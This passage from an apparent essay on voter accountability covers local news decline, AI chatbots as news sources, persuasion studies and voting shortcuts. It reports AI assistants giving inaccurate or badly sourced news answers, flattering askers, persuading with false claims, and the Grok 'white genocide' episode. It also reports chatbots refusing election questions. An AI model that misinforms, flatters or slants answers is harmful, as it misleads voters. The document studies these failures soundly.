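The most convincing explanation is publicity. A household that receives a leaflet doesn't know whether anyone else did, whereas a radio report reaches a whole town, where people discuss it and challengers can campaign on it. In the small city of Viçosa, the mayor lost by 200 votes after his opponent showed the audit's findings on a large screen in the centre of town. *Mass Political Information on Social Media* (Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct test in Mexico, which aimed Facebook advertisements about irregular municipal spending at 20% of adults in some municipalities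 and 80% in others. Where the audits had found little or nothing wrong, the governing party gained 6 to 7 points in the targeted areas. The gains were larger in the 80% municipalities, and even people in untargeted areas there voted differently. But the clear effect was a reward for clean government, so the experiment is weaker evidence that publicity leads voters to punish bad governments.

### A bad day for a disaster

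Even a dramatic event may go unnoticed if it happens on a busy news day. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, examined about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002. They measured how crowded the news was by how much time American television gave its top three stories each day. The Olympic Games, for instance, take up time on the evening news but have no bearing on how badly an earthquake victim needs help.

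Disasters that coincided with other big stories got less coverage and were less likely to receive American relief. A disaster on the busiest news days had to kill about six times as many people as one on the quietest days to have the same chance of relief. The victims could not vote in American elections, so officials seem to have responded to what their own public was watching.

The type of disaster mattered even more than the day. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that almost 40,000 people had to die in a food shortage for it to have the same chance of appearing on American television news as a volcanic eruption that killed one person. A food shortage looks much the same from week to week, without the particular date or spectacular footage of an eruption.

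Slow stories have the advantage of staying publishable for longer. An editor can hold a report on a ministry's shrinking staff until the Olympics are over, whereas news of an earthquake is out of date within a fortnight. But because the report is never urgent, a fresher story can displace it every week.

### Fewer people to write the story

The United States is losing the newspapers that much of this evidence depends on. Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), based on the annual count by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, reports that 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026. About 5,400 remain, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004. There are 238 counties with no local news source, 26 more than a year earlier.

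The previous count found 136 closures in a year (Poynter, 2025). The new figure covers up to 14 months, or about 146 closures a year, so the yearly rate has risen less than the total. But closure counts miss papers that survive with hardly any reporters. The publisher McClatchy laid off more than 90 workers in 2026, and according to a union quoted in Common Dreams' *'A Damn Bloodbath'*, this left Tacoma, Washington, without a dedicated reporter on city hall, the county government or the local schools. Readers who get their news from AI summaries without visiting a paper's website add to the financial pressure.

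The effect of a newspaper's closure is hard to measure because towns that lose their paper are often losing people and businesses too. The *Cincinnati Post* is a useful case because a contract had fixed its closing date 30 years in advance. *Do Newspapers Matter?* (Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido, 2013) found that after the *Post* closed at the end of 2007, fewer people ran for local office in the Kentucky suburbs that had relied on it most, turnout fell, and incumbents became more likely to win. The estimates are imprecise, and all the effects except lower turnout faded within three years.

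Newsroom cuts may matter too, even when a paper stays open. Rubado and Jennings (2020) studied two decades of mayoral elections in California and found weaker competition in cities whose papers had cut their newsrooms most sharply. Voters who lose a local paper also seem to rely more on national parties. Darr, Hitt and Dunaway (2018), in *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior*, found that split-ticket voting, in which a person backs different parties for different offices, fell by 1.9% in counties that lost a paper, compared with similar counties that did not. The change is small, but it works against retrospective voting, because people who choose every official by party are not judging any of them on results.

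A 2020 study by Gao, Lee and Murphy, cited in Shelton's (2026) newspaper column *Why Local News Still Matters*, found that local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a paper closed, or about $650,000 on an average bond issue. Lenders probably charge more when nobody is watching how officials spend the money. Murphy and the advocacy group Rebuild Local News estimated in June 2026 that news deserts cost local governments $1.1 billion a year, or $38 per household living in one. This implies about 29 million households, or more than 70 million people, but Medill counts only about 50 million Americans with limited or no access to local news. The estimate therefore probably uses a broader definition of a news desert, and its total is less certain than the findings of the closure study behind it.

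### Stories without a date

The small city of Bell, California, shows how long a slow harm can go unreported even when the facts are public. Its leaders raised their own pay at open meetings that no reporter attended. The city manager's salary rose from $72,000 in 1993 to $787,637 in 2010, an average increase of about 15% a year. The *Los Angeles Times* story turned 17 years of gradual harm into a single news event, and voters removed the council within a year.

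An audit can also give reporters an event to cover. The Brazilian reports each gathered up to three years of small thefts into a single document with a publication date and a mayor's name. Reporters can also create the event themselves, without an official report. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the *Connecticut Mirror*, a nonprofit website, and ProPublica, an investigative outlet, spent about two years examining state rules that let towing companies sell a person's car 15 days after taking it. The legislature changed the law. So the press can expose a harm without a crisis, but somebody has to pay for months or years of work that may not produce a story.

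These cases were also easier to expose because readers needed no expert to see what was wrong with a salary of $787,637 or a road that cost five times its value. A reporter who discovered that the ministry's AI system decided half of all claims would have to explain why this was bad, while the minister pointed to shorter waiting times. The best stories would probably be local, such as one about a benefits office where no one could explain a refusal, but the jobs of reporters who visit such offices are disappearing fastest.

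In Brazil, mayors lost votes only when an audit was worse than voters had expected. A single audit at the end of the ministry's second term would surprise voters who still believed that the system decided only one claim in ten. Yearly reports would inform them better, but each would show only a modest rise, and after two or three, voters would expect the next. This suggests that the government might lose fewer votes by publishing the figures every year than by hiding them until someone found out.

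## AI systems between voters and the news

Suppose a newspaper reports that few people at the ministry can still judge a claim. Many voters will never open the story. Some will read a two-sentence summary above their search results, and others will hear about it only if they ask a chatbot the right question. These AI systems can mislead voters by giving them false information, leaving out something they need to know, or repeating the same mistake to millions of people at once. The evidence that they give false information is good, the evidence that they leave out important information is indirect, and the danger of a shared mistake is still mostly conjecture.

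### How many people get news from AI

Chatbots are a minor source of news, but their use is growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on its yearly survey of news audiences, reports that 10% of people get news from a chatbot each week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% call AI their main source of news.

Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found in 2025 that 9% of US adults got news from AI chatbots often or sometimes, while 75% never did. In November 2026 the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported a newer Pew figure of about one in seven. If both surveys counted the same kind of use, the share grew by more than half in a year.

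Other surveys give different figures, partly because their questions differ. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), a Portuguese newspaper's account of a second Reuters Institute survey, puts weekly use in the United States at 12%, about the same as CNN's online reach. Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* reports that 21% of British adults told the media regulator Ofcom they had used AI for news in the past month. Press Gazette also noted that the yearly Reuters Institute survey showed no rise in either country.

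About half of Americans use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using them for information about the 2026 midterms, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Most of those people wanted to know about candidates or issues. The figures come from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, three weeks before the vote.

Far more people come across AI answers than go looking for them. Across nine countries, 57% of people had seen an AI answer or summary in a search engine in the previous week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). The AI intermediary that reaches the most voters is therefore probably the summary at the top of the search results.

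People use these systems mainly because they are convenient. In the survey that Simon describes, 64% gave faster and easier answers as a main reason, and only 21% said the information was more reliable than elsewhere. AI therefore reduces the time and effort needed to become informed. Downs's selfish voter would still not spend a minute on it, but a voter who feels a duty to be informed may well spend a minute asking a question when she would not have spent an evening reading.

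### Where the answers come from

A chatbot usually answers a question about the news by searching for articles and writing a reply based on them. Business deals partly determine which articles it finds. In December 2026, Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results* noted that Apple had agreed with more than 20 news organisations, including the Associated Press, CNN, Newsmax and the BBC, to supply news to its assistant Siri. Such deals should make answers more accurate, but large national and international outlets are unlikely to have sent a reporter to a benefits office where nobody could explain why a claim was refused.

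Governments can influence chatbots' answers without a deal with AI companies, because the companies train their models on text from the web. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, found that models gave more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That pattern could have other causes, so the researchers looked closely at China. Material that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated appeared in training data, and training an openly available model on more of it made the model's answers about China's leaders and institutions more positive. Commercial chatbots also answered more positively about them in Chinese than in English. This is good evidence that a state can shape answers by controlling the press, even if it never intended to influence a chatbot.

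Owners have more direct control because they write the standing instructions that a chatbot follows in every conversation. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to those instructions. Users noticed at once because the claims were so out of place. An instruction to judge ministries by their waiting times would have been much harder to notice, but the Grok case is not evidence that any owner has tried anything so subtle.

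Ordinary political bias is hard to measure. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a 2024 review by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, reports that models lean libertarian and progressive when researchers force them to choose between fixed answers, but tend to give balanced replies and often refuse to take sides when people ask questions in the usual way. Refusing to take sides can itself be a fault, because when a question has a clear answer, a balanced reply protects whoever is to blame.

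### How often the answers are wrong

The best-known audit of AI news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%.

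Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each of the four supplied a quarter of the answers.

The 20% matters more to a voter than the 45%, because an answer with a missing attribution can still be true. If one answer in five has a major accuracy problem and the errors are independent, someone who asks five questions has a 67% chance of getting at least one such answer. However, the auditors worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for audiences, and they chose the questions. The assistants have also changed since the audit, and the BBC had already seen some improvement between its own study earlier in 2025 and this one. The audit shows that errors were common and occurred in every language it covered, but its percentages are not a reliable estimate of the error rate of today's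 assistants.

An assistant's phrasing can mislead even when its facts are right. The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with the audit lists as problems an over-confident tone, refusals to answer legitimate questions, and answers that change with the wording of a question or flatter the person asking. A Blue party supporter who asks why the ministry has improved may get a different account from someone who asks whether it has.

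Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that only 24% of Americans who got news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true, and about half at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. Yet 72% of people who used AI for news in the survey that Simon describes trusted the answers. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), many respondents said they checked AI search answers against other sources, especially on health and politics, but people tend to overstate how careful they are.

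### Fewer visits to the source

Browsing records are more reliable than what people say they do. Pew researchers tracked the web use of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a page of Google results included an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link within the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. This was not an experiment, and Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than for others. Part of the gap may therefore come from the questions themselves, since people who ask when the polls close, for example, have no need to click on anything.

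The Reuters Institute found that 4% of all people in 27 countries said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. But only 9% used chatbots for news, so nearly half of those users said they clicked through. Those who did were more likely than search users to be checking the information or its source.

Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google Search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. The Reuters Institute did not attribute the whole fall to AI, and audiences were also moving to social media and video. Whatever the cause, a newspaper that loses a third of its search visitors loses advertising and possible subscribers,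 and it may have to cut the reporters whose work the AI summaries use.

Google also treats sudden and slow stories differently. According to the Reuters Institute, it does not show AI summaries for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows links to original reporting instead. Broader questions about the news can still bring up a summary. A voter who searches for the home-care mistake on the day it happens would probably see journalists' own reports. If she searches a year later for how the ministry decides claims, she is more likely to get an AI summary. So AI summaries are most likely to come between voters and the reporting on slow harms, which voters already find hardest to notice.

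### Changing voters' minds

AI systems can also try to persuade people, though the early trials that Summerfield and colleagues reviewed found modest effects. Messages written by OpenAI's GPT-3 raised Americans' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2 to 4 percentage points. In one study, messages from its successor, GPT-4, were more persuasive than those of experts such as political consultants. In another, a model from the AI company Anthropic did no better than ordinary people. None of the three studies that tested tailoring AI messages to their readers found a significant gain.

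Conversations with chatbots have had larger effects. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues asked people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates in an election. Before the American election of 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Both shifts were small, but the first was larger than the usual effect of a television advertisement. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, some of it wrong. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

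*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025) helps explain the errors. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while adapting its arguments to the individual helped much less. The most persuasive models filled their replies with information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained a month later.

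In the 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that newer AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a survey answer because the donor gives up money.

These experiments show what happens when people listen to a persuasive chatbot, but in a real campaign most people don't. If all of the 8% of Americans who used chatbots for midterm information had talked to one that favoured the same candidate, and each had moved by 3.9 points, the average opinion of all adults would have moved by about 0.3 points. If the effect faded as it did in Britain, about 0.12 points would have been left after a month. A slant in AI search summaries that reached 57% of people would need to move each of them by only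 about half a point to have the same initial effect. Summerfield and colleagues warn that even weak biases could matter when so many people use the same systems, but nobody has yet measured such a shift in an actual election.

The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that fears of AI disinformation have now proved exaggerated twice, in 2024 and in the 2026 midterms. It says voters are discerning, and that serious misinformation makes up a small part of what people see online and mostly reaches those already inclined to believe it. This fits the small numbers above, though Cato's analysis includes no measurements of its own. Cato is mainly responding to predictions that forged videos and false stories would disrupt an election, but an election can run smoothly while voters know less about how the government has performed.

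### What voters can learn from a chatbot

Chatbots can also persuade people out of false beliefs. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who believed conspiracy theories, such as that the American government planned the 11 September 2001 attacks, discussed them with a chatbot. Three rounds of conversation reduced their belief by up to 20%, and the effect could last for two months. That is longer than many forms of persuasion last, perhaps because the chatbot could answer each person's own reasons for believing the theory.

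Chatbots can teach ordinary political facts too. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues reported randomised trials with about 2,900 people in Britain, who researched political questions with either a chatbot or a web search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. Since people choose chatbots for their speed, a tool that teaches as much as a search engine in less time could leave the public better informed.

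These results are hard to dismiss, and they weaken any claim that AI makes voters ignorant in general. They are also consistent with the EBU's audit, because a source that is wrong one time in five can still improve the knowledge of someone who would otherwise have guessed. But the researchers in the knowledge trials decided which subjects people looked up, whereas outside a trial voters have to think of the questions themselves.

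### The question nobody asks

In the Reuters Institute's survey, the most common way people used chatbots for news was to ask follow-up questions, which 42% of those users did. After the home-care mistake, a voter could ask a chatbot why it happened, whether it had happened before and who had signed the contract, and she might learn much faster than a newspaper reader would. But a follow-up question depends on an earlier story to prompt it, so without the mistake she would have had no reason to ask.

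She might still ask how the ministry is performing. An answer that gave only the shorter waiting times would be accurate but would omit the loss of qualified staff. A newspaper can put that loss on its front page, where people who never thought to ask about it can see it. A chatbot could in principle mention it unprompted, but only if its designers decided this was worth the user's time and someone had already published the staff numbers where the chatbot could find them.

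No study has yet tested whether people who rely on AI for news know less about slow changes than people who read newspapers. Publishers have lost visits and local reporting has declined, but the claim that this affects what voters know about a particular ministry is an inference. A sensible test would ask both groups about a gradual change that received little coverage and about a recent scandal, then compare how much they know about each.

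Errors that many voters share would be more dangerous than errors that vary from voter to voter, since even a slight correlation between voters' mistakes can leave a vast electorate little wiser than a few dozen people. AI systems could produce shared errors because many people use the same few assistants. ECO reports that 34% of people in the nine countries use ChatGPT each week and 24% use Gemini, while no other system reaches more than 11%. Different assistants may also draw on the same flawed pages, and one system can repeat another's mistakes when it draws on AI-written text. Pew Research Center's *Why Americans use AI chatbots for health* reports that one in ten of 10,000 web pages sampled in July 2026 showed signs that AI had written or heavily edited them.

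On the other hand, voters have long shared news sources. Press Gazette reports that 77% of Britons had used the BBC for news in the previous month, far more than use any AI system. Chatbots also don't give everyone the same answer. If their replies lean toward the asker's views, Blue and Red voters may make opposite mistakes, which would partly cancel out in a national vote but leave the two sides unable to agree on what happened.

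When the BBC broadcasts a mistake, its rivals and the people concerned can hear it and demand a correction. A chatbot answers each user in private, and a minister whose record it has flattered has no reason to complain. Regular audits could reveal mistakes that systems share by putting the same questions to all of them, as the EBU did. But auditors need something to compare the answers with. They could easily catch an assistant that got the ministry's waiting times wrong, but they could catch one that left out the loss of qualified staff only if a reporter, a union or the ministry itself had already counted those losses.

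## Party labels, endorsements and other shortcuts

Even if a union counted the qualified staff the ministry had lost, most voters would never read its figures. Some political scientists think they would not need to. A voter who knows only that the caseworkers' union opposes the AI system, and that she usually agrees with unions, already has some basis for judging it. The union's opposition is a cue, a simple fact that stands in for detailed knowledge. The most common cue is the party label on a ballot paper.

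Samuel Popkin made the general case for shortcuts in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991). He accepted Downs's point that studying politics rarely repays the effort, but argued that people learn a good deal about it as a by-product of daily life and fill in the rest from cues. In his best-known example, President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale without removing the corn husk while campaigning in Texas in 1976. Popkin thought Mexican American voters could reasonably treat this as a quick test of how well Ford understood them. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels questioned the test's reliability, pointing out that neither he nor Popkin knew whether those voters were right to infer that Ford was less sensitive to their concerns than Ronald Reagan, his rival for the nomination.

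### California's insurance measures

California offered a better test in 1988, when voters faced five competing ballot measures on car insurance. The two main parties did not split over the measures, so party labels gave voters little help. Campaigners spent more than $80 million, most of it from insurance companies, which passed some of the money through organisations that looked like consumer groups.

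In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) asked voters leaving polling stations what each ballot measure would do and which ones the insurance industry supported. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the choices of poorly informed voters and those of well-informed voters who also knew the industry's position.

| Measure | Knew the industry's position | Did not know it | Knew it (stricter scoring) | Did not know it (stricter scoring) |
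|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

The first two columns of figures use Lupia's measure of knowledge, which gave people credit for every wrong option they left blank. Someone who guessed at random would have counted as well informed almost half the time. The last two columns subtract a point for each wrong answer and give nothing for blanks. The shortcut looks less effective by this measure, but poorly informed voters who had it still came much closer to the well-informed than those who lacked it.

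Lupia's comparison assumes that the well-informed voted well. His questions tested whether people knew what the measures contained, and a voter can know that without knowing whether a measure would lower her premiums. Well-informed and less informed voters may also have voted alike because they disliked insurance companies. Lupia relied on such evidence in *Are the State’s Voters Up to the Task?*, which argued before California's 2003 vote on removing its governor that even the least informed could vote competently, given so many endorsements.

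### When to trust a cue

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), Lupia sets out a model he built with Mathew McCubbins of when a voter can learn from someone else's advice. A speaker tells a voter whether a proposal would leave her better or worse off. She puts the probability that he shares her interests at c and the probability that he knows the answer at k. A speaker who knows the answer tells the truth if he shares her interests and lies if his interests conflict with hers. She can learn from him only if c is above one half and k is above zero.

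Suppose a voter is initially 70% sure that the ministry's AI system is good for her, and a speaker certainly knows whether it is. If he warns her against it, she should change her mind only if she thinks there is more than a 70% chance that he shares her interests.

People who don't trust a speaker may still have reason to believe a claim if somebody might check it, if lying carries a penalty, or if the speaker visibly gives something up to make it. Lupia and McCubbins tested this by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them "heads" or "tails", and hidden rolls of a die determined what the adviser knew and whether he earned money when they were right or when they were wrong. Lupia and McCubbins predicted that people would follow the advice, and benefit from it, when checking was likely enough or the penalty for lying was large enough. The results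 largely matched this prediction.

The cost of speaking helps explain why insurers' views were so useful to voters in 1988. In the model, voters can't learn anything from an opponent's words alone, because if voters did the opposite of whatever insurers said, insurers would say the opposite of what they wanted. But insurers spent more than $65 million, and companies don't spend that much to defeat a measure they like, so even voters who distrusted them could learn from their spending.

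In the model, a voter will follow someone she believes to be knowledgeable and on her side, but she will choose well only if those beliefs are correct.

### Voters whom shortcuts did not help

Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins later tested, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, whether voters who know a cue are better at voting for what they want. They studied California's Proposition 7 of 2008, which would have required utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Utilities opposed it, and the campaign against it spent almost $30 million. The researchers interviewed 1,002 people leaving polling stations in San Diego. Early in the interview they asked whether people wanted much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills, and several minutes later they asked how they had voted.

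About a quarter voted against the preference they had stated. Neither knowing the utilities' position nor knowing the measure's main facts made a measurable difference to this. Only about 17 of the 717 voters analysed (2.4%) answered all three knowledge questions correctly, so the study could easily have missed an advantage for the best informed. Some people who wanted renewable energy may also have thought this measure was badly designed.

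Errors ran mostly in one direction, however. Among people who favoured renewable energy, 35.7% voted no, while only 12.5% of those who did not favour it voted yes. This fits an older idea that voters who find a measure confusing reject it to be safe. If an AI system were already in place, the same caution would protect it, because voters would be rejecting a confusing proposal to restrict it.

*Uninformed Votes* (Bartels, 1996) applied a similar test to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Bartels used survey data to estimate how votes differed between more and less knowledgeable people with similar social backgrounds, and from this calculated how each person would probably have voted with the highest level of knowledge. If cues made up for ignorance, these calculated votes would match the real ones. But an average voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed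 from the fully informed estimate by about 10 percentage points, which put real choices roughly halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses.

Some of these errors cancelled out across the electorate, but presidents seeking re-election, or their parties, still did almost 5 points better than they would have among fully informed voters. Democrats did almost 2 points better. The method assumes that people who know little would, if informed, vote like knowledgeable people of the same age, income and so on, but people who follow politics closely may differ from them in other ways. If the estimate is roughly right, slow harms are harder to punish, because the voters least likely to have noticed a harm already lean towards whoever is in office.

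Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, studied how people use shortcuts by running mock presidential campaigns with invented candidates for 657 adults. Headlines such as a candidate's stand on defence scrolled down a computer screen faster than anyone could open them all, and the researchers recorded which ones each person opened. They counted a vote as correct if it went to the candidate who best matched the voter's own views on the things they had looked up.

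Relying heavily on party, ideology and endorsements raised the chance of a correct vote by 20% among people who knew a lot about politics, but lowered it by almost 21% among people who knew little. Shortcuts seem to require background knowledge, since a voter learns little from a women's organisation's endorsement if she doesn't know what the organisation stands for. But people decided for themselves how much to rely on shortcuts, so those who relied on them heavily may have differed in other ways. The mock campaign also lasted little more than half an hour.

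Lau and Redlawsk also found that shortcuts could mislead knowledgeable people. In some campaigns the other party's candidate held that party's usual mixture of views, and in others he was very liberal on some issues and very conservative on others. When the candidate was typical, knowledgeable people who relied on party labels voted correctly 81% of the time, compared with 55% for those who did not. When he was unusual, those who relied on party labels voted correctly 58% of the time, compared with 77% for those who did not.

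People may also have learned something false. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues, in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, distinguished being uninformed from confidently holding wrong beliefs, and found that many Americans were misinformed about welfare. Such beliefs made people less receptive to correct facts, and could make the public's overall preferences very different from what they would be if people had the facts right. In *Reconsidering the Rational Public* (2012), Kuklinski and Quirk argued that research on shortcuts had been too quick to assume that a convenient rule is also a good one. For example, a voter who wrongly believes that a person at the ministry reviews every claim will misread a union's warning, because she thinks the danger has already been dealt with.

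### Who gives a clear signal on AI

A cue can help voters punish gradual loss of control only if they recognise the group that gives it and know what the group wants. The group must also know the subject, and the candidates must differ on it, or voters will learn nothing from the group's endorsement.

Party labels are a weak cue on AI in the United States. In May 2025 the Republican majority in the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In 2024 California's Democratic legislature passed a safety bill for the most advanced AI models, and the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. Voters who infer a candidate's position on AI from the candidate's party are in the same situation as Lau and Redlawsk's experts facing the unusual candidate.

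Unions give a clearer signal, but it concerns jobs. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have campaigned for laws requiring a human driver in self-driving trucks. A union of caseworkers would oppose the ministry's system even if it treated claimants perfectly, so voters learn little from its opposition about whether people are losing control of the system. The union's inside knowledge is more useful to them, provided that somebody else can check what it reports.

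Churches have less to gain from the outcome, and many people trust them on moral questions. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) says people must remain responsible for decisions made with AI. But churches rarely tell people which candidate to support, and any candidate can easily endorse such general principles.

AI companies probably know the most about their systems, but voters can't easily tell whether a company's interests match their own. Most voters have never heard of the groups that campaign for AI safety. Companies and safety groups have also given the same warning. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

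### Companies that ask for rules

People tend to believe someone who argues against his own interests, as a company seems to do when it asks for regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A voter could take this as a sincere and informed warning, but she could also suspect that licences would keep out smaller rivals, or that asking for rules is good publicity.

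When a company asks for strict AI rules, how much a voter should learn from the request depends on how often companies would make it even if the danger were small. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI needs strict rules, and that a company would ask for them 80% of the time if AI does need them. If companies would also ask 60% of the time when strict rules were unnecessary, for instance to hamper competitors, the request should raise her estimate only to 36%. If they would ask 10% of the time when the rules were unnecessary, her estimate should rise to 77%.

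A company gives up little by calling for regulation in general, so such a call is closer to the first case. Support for a particular bill that would bind the company is better evidence. In 2024, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's AI safety bill. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A voter who followed the debate could tell apart three organisations whose leaders had backed the same sentence a year earlier. However, few voters follow state bills, and because Newsom vetoed this one, even those who did had no party to reward for its contents.

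### Chatbots as voting advisers

Voters can also ask a chatbot whom to vote for, as people in several European countries have long done with websites. On Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, users say whether they agree with 38 political statements and see how closely their answers match those each party has supplied and approved. They can also look up every party's answers and the reasons it gave. By Lupia and McCubbins's test, the site is a good adviser, because anyone can check it and a party that misstated its position would do so in public.

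Chatbots have done worse than voting-advice websites. Before the October 2025 parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established voting-advice websites, using invented voters whose views matched particular parties. In 56% of cases, the chatbots ranked either the far-right Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance of Labour and the Greens first. Those parties together won 46 of 150 seats, or 31%, in the election. The chatbots almost never recommended some smaller parties, even to users whose views matched them exactly. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

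Such errors can arise without any political motive. A model's web training data probably contains far more about the most prominent party on each side than about the less prominent parties close to it. Models may also have a political lean. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, in *The political ideology of conversational AI* (2023), gave an early version of ChatGPT statements from German and Dutch voting-advice websites, and its answers came closest to the Green parties in both countries. Later models may answer differently. The Dutch result was more like a pull towards both ends of the political spectrum.

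Some companies have their chatbots refuse election questions. Google, for example, began restricting its Gemini chatbot's answers to such questions in 2024. This prevents bad advice but also withholds simple facts about candidates' records, unless the chatbot refers people to a better source. Few Americans asked chatbots about the 2026 midterms, so the advice and the refusals probably affected few votes there.

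Voting-advice websites can miss slow harms because their designers favour statements on which parties disagree. A statement that every party answers alike can't help users choose. If the Blues and the Reds both intend to keep the ministry's AI system, a website would probably leave it out, and users would have no sign that it was an issue.

A chatbot could do better, because a voter can ask it whether any party has promised to keep enough staff to decide claims by hand, then check the answer by following its links to the manifestos. Here the correct answer would be that neither party has. But the chatbot may name the closest match anyway, and she may vote for that party because of a promise it never made.

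## Tracing a harm to someone on the ballot

A voter who knows what each party promises still has to work out whose record she is judging. In Britain, one party usually controls both the government and the House of Commons, so a voter angry about unemployment knows which party to vote against. In Belgium or Italy, she may face a coalition of several parties, each of which can blame its partners for economic policy.

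G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten (1993) used this difference to explain why researchers had found economic voting in some countries but struggled to show it consistently across many. In economic voting, voters reward or punish a government for the state of the economy. Powell and Whitten argued that it depends on clarity of responsibility, meaning how easily voters can tell which politicians or parties control policy. Governments lost votes when the economy did badly where clarity was high, but voters did not seem to hold them responsible where it was low.

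Their index of clarity combined five features of a political system. Responsibility is clearer if governing parties vote together, keep legislative committee chairs for themselves and face no strong opposition in a second chamber. It is less clear if coalitions are common, or minority governments that need other parties' votes to pass laws. Britain, Canada and Japan were among the clear cases, and Germany, Italy and Denmark among the unclear ones.

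This index mixes how far a country's formal rules divide power with how united its current government is. *Clarity of responsibility* (2013), by Sara Hobolt, James Tilley and Susan Banducci, separated the two. In surveys from 27 European countries, voters judged governments on the economy and public services mainly where they could identify a cohesive governing party or group. Formal rules had no direct effect. If this is right, clarity can change as soon as a single-party government replaces a quarrelling coalition. But *A research note on accountability and institutional clarity* found that formal divisions of power do matter, including those between national and regional government.

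The evidence that voters punish governments more where responsibility is clear is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. The political scientists Raymond Duch and Randolph Stevenson called the evidence from election results "fragile". *Clarifying Clarity of Responsibility* criticises analysing countries with clear and unclear responsibility separately. Suppose a one-point rise in unemployment loses the government 0.6 points of the vote in clear countries and 0.3 in unclear ones, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the first result is statistically significant, which looks like a difference between the two groups. But the gap of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.28, so chance could easily have produced it.

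Voters also need somewhere to take their votes. *Divided We Fall* (2009) examined 145 elections in 17 parliamentary democracies between 1965 and 1997 and found that unemployment hurt governments more when they faced fewer opposition parties. It measured this by the effective number of opposition parties,

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …),

where each s is one party's share of the opposition's seats. Two equal parties give 2, while one party with 80% of the seats and two with 10% each give about 1.5. The effect was about as strong as that of clarity itself.

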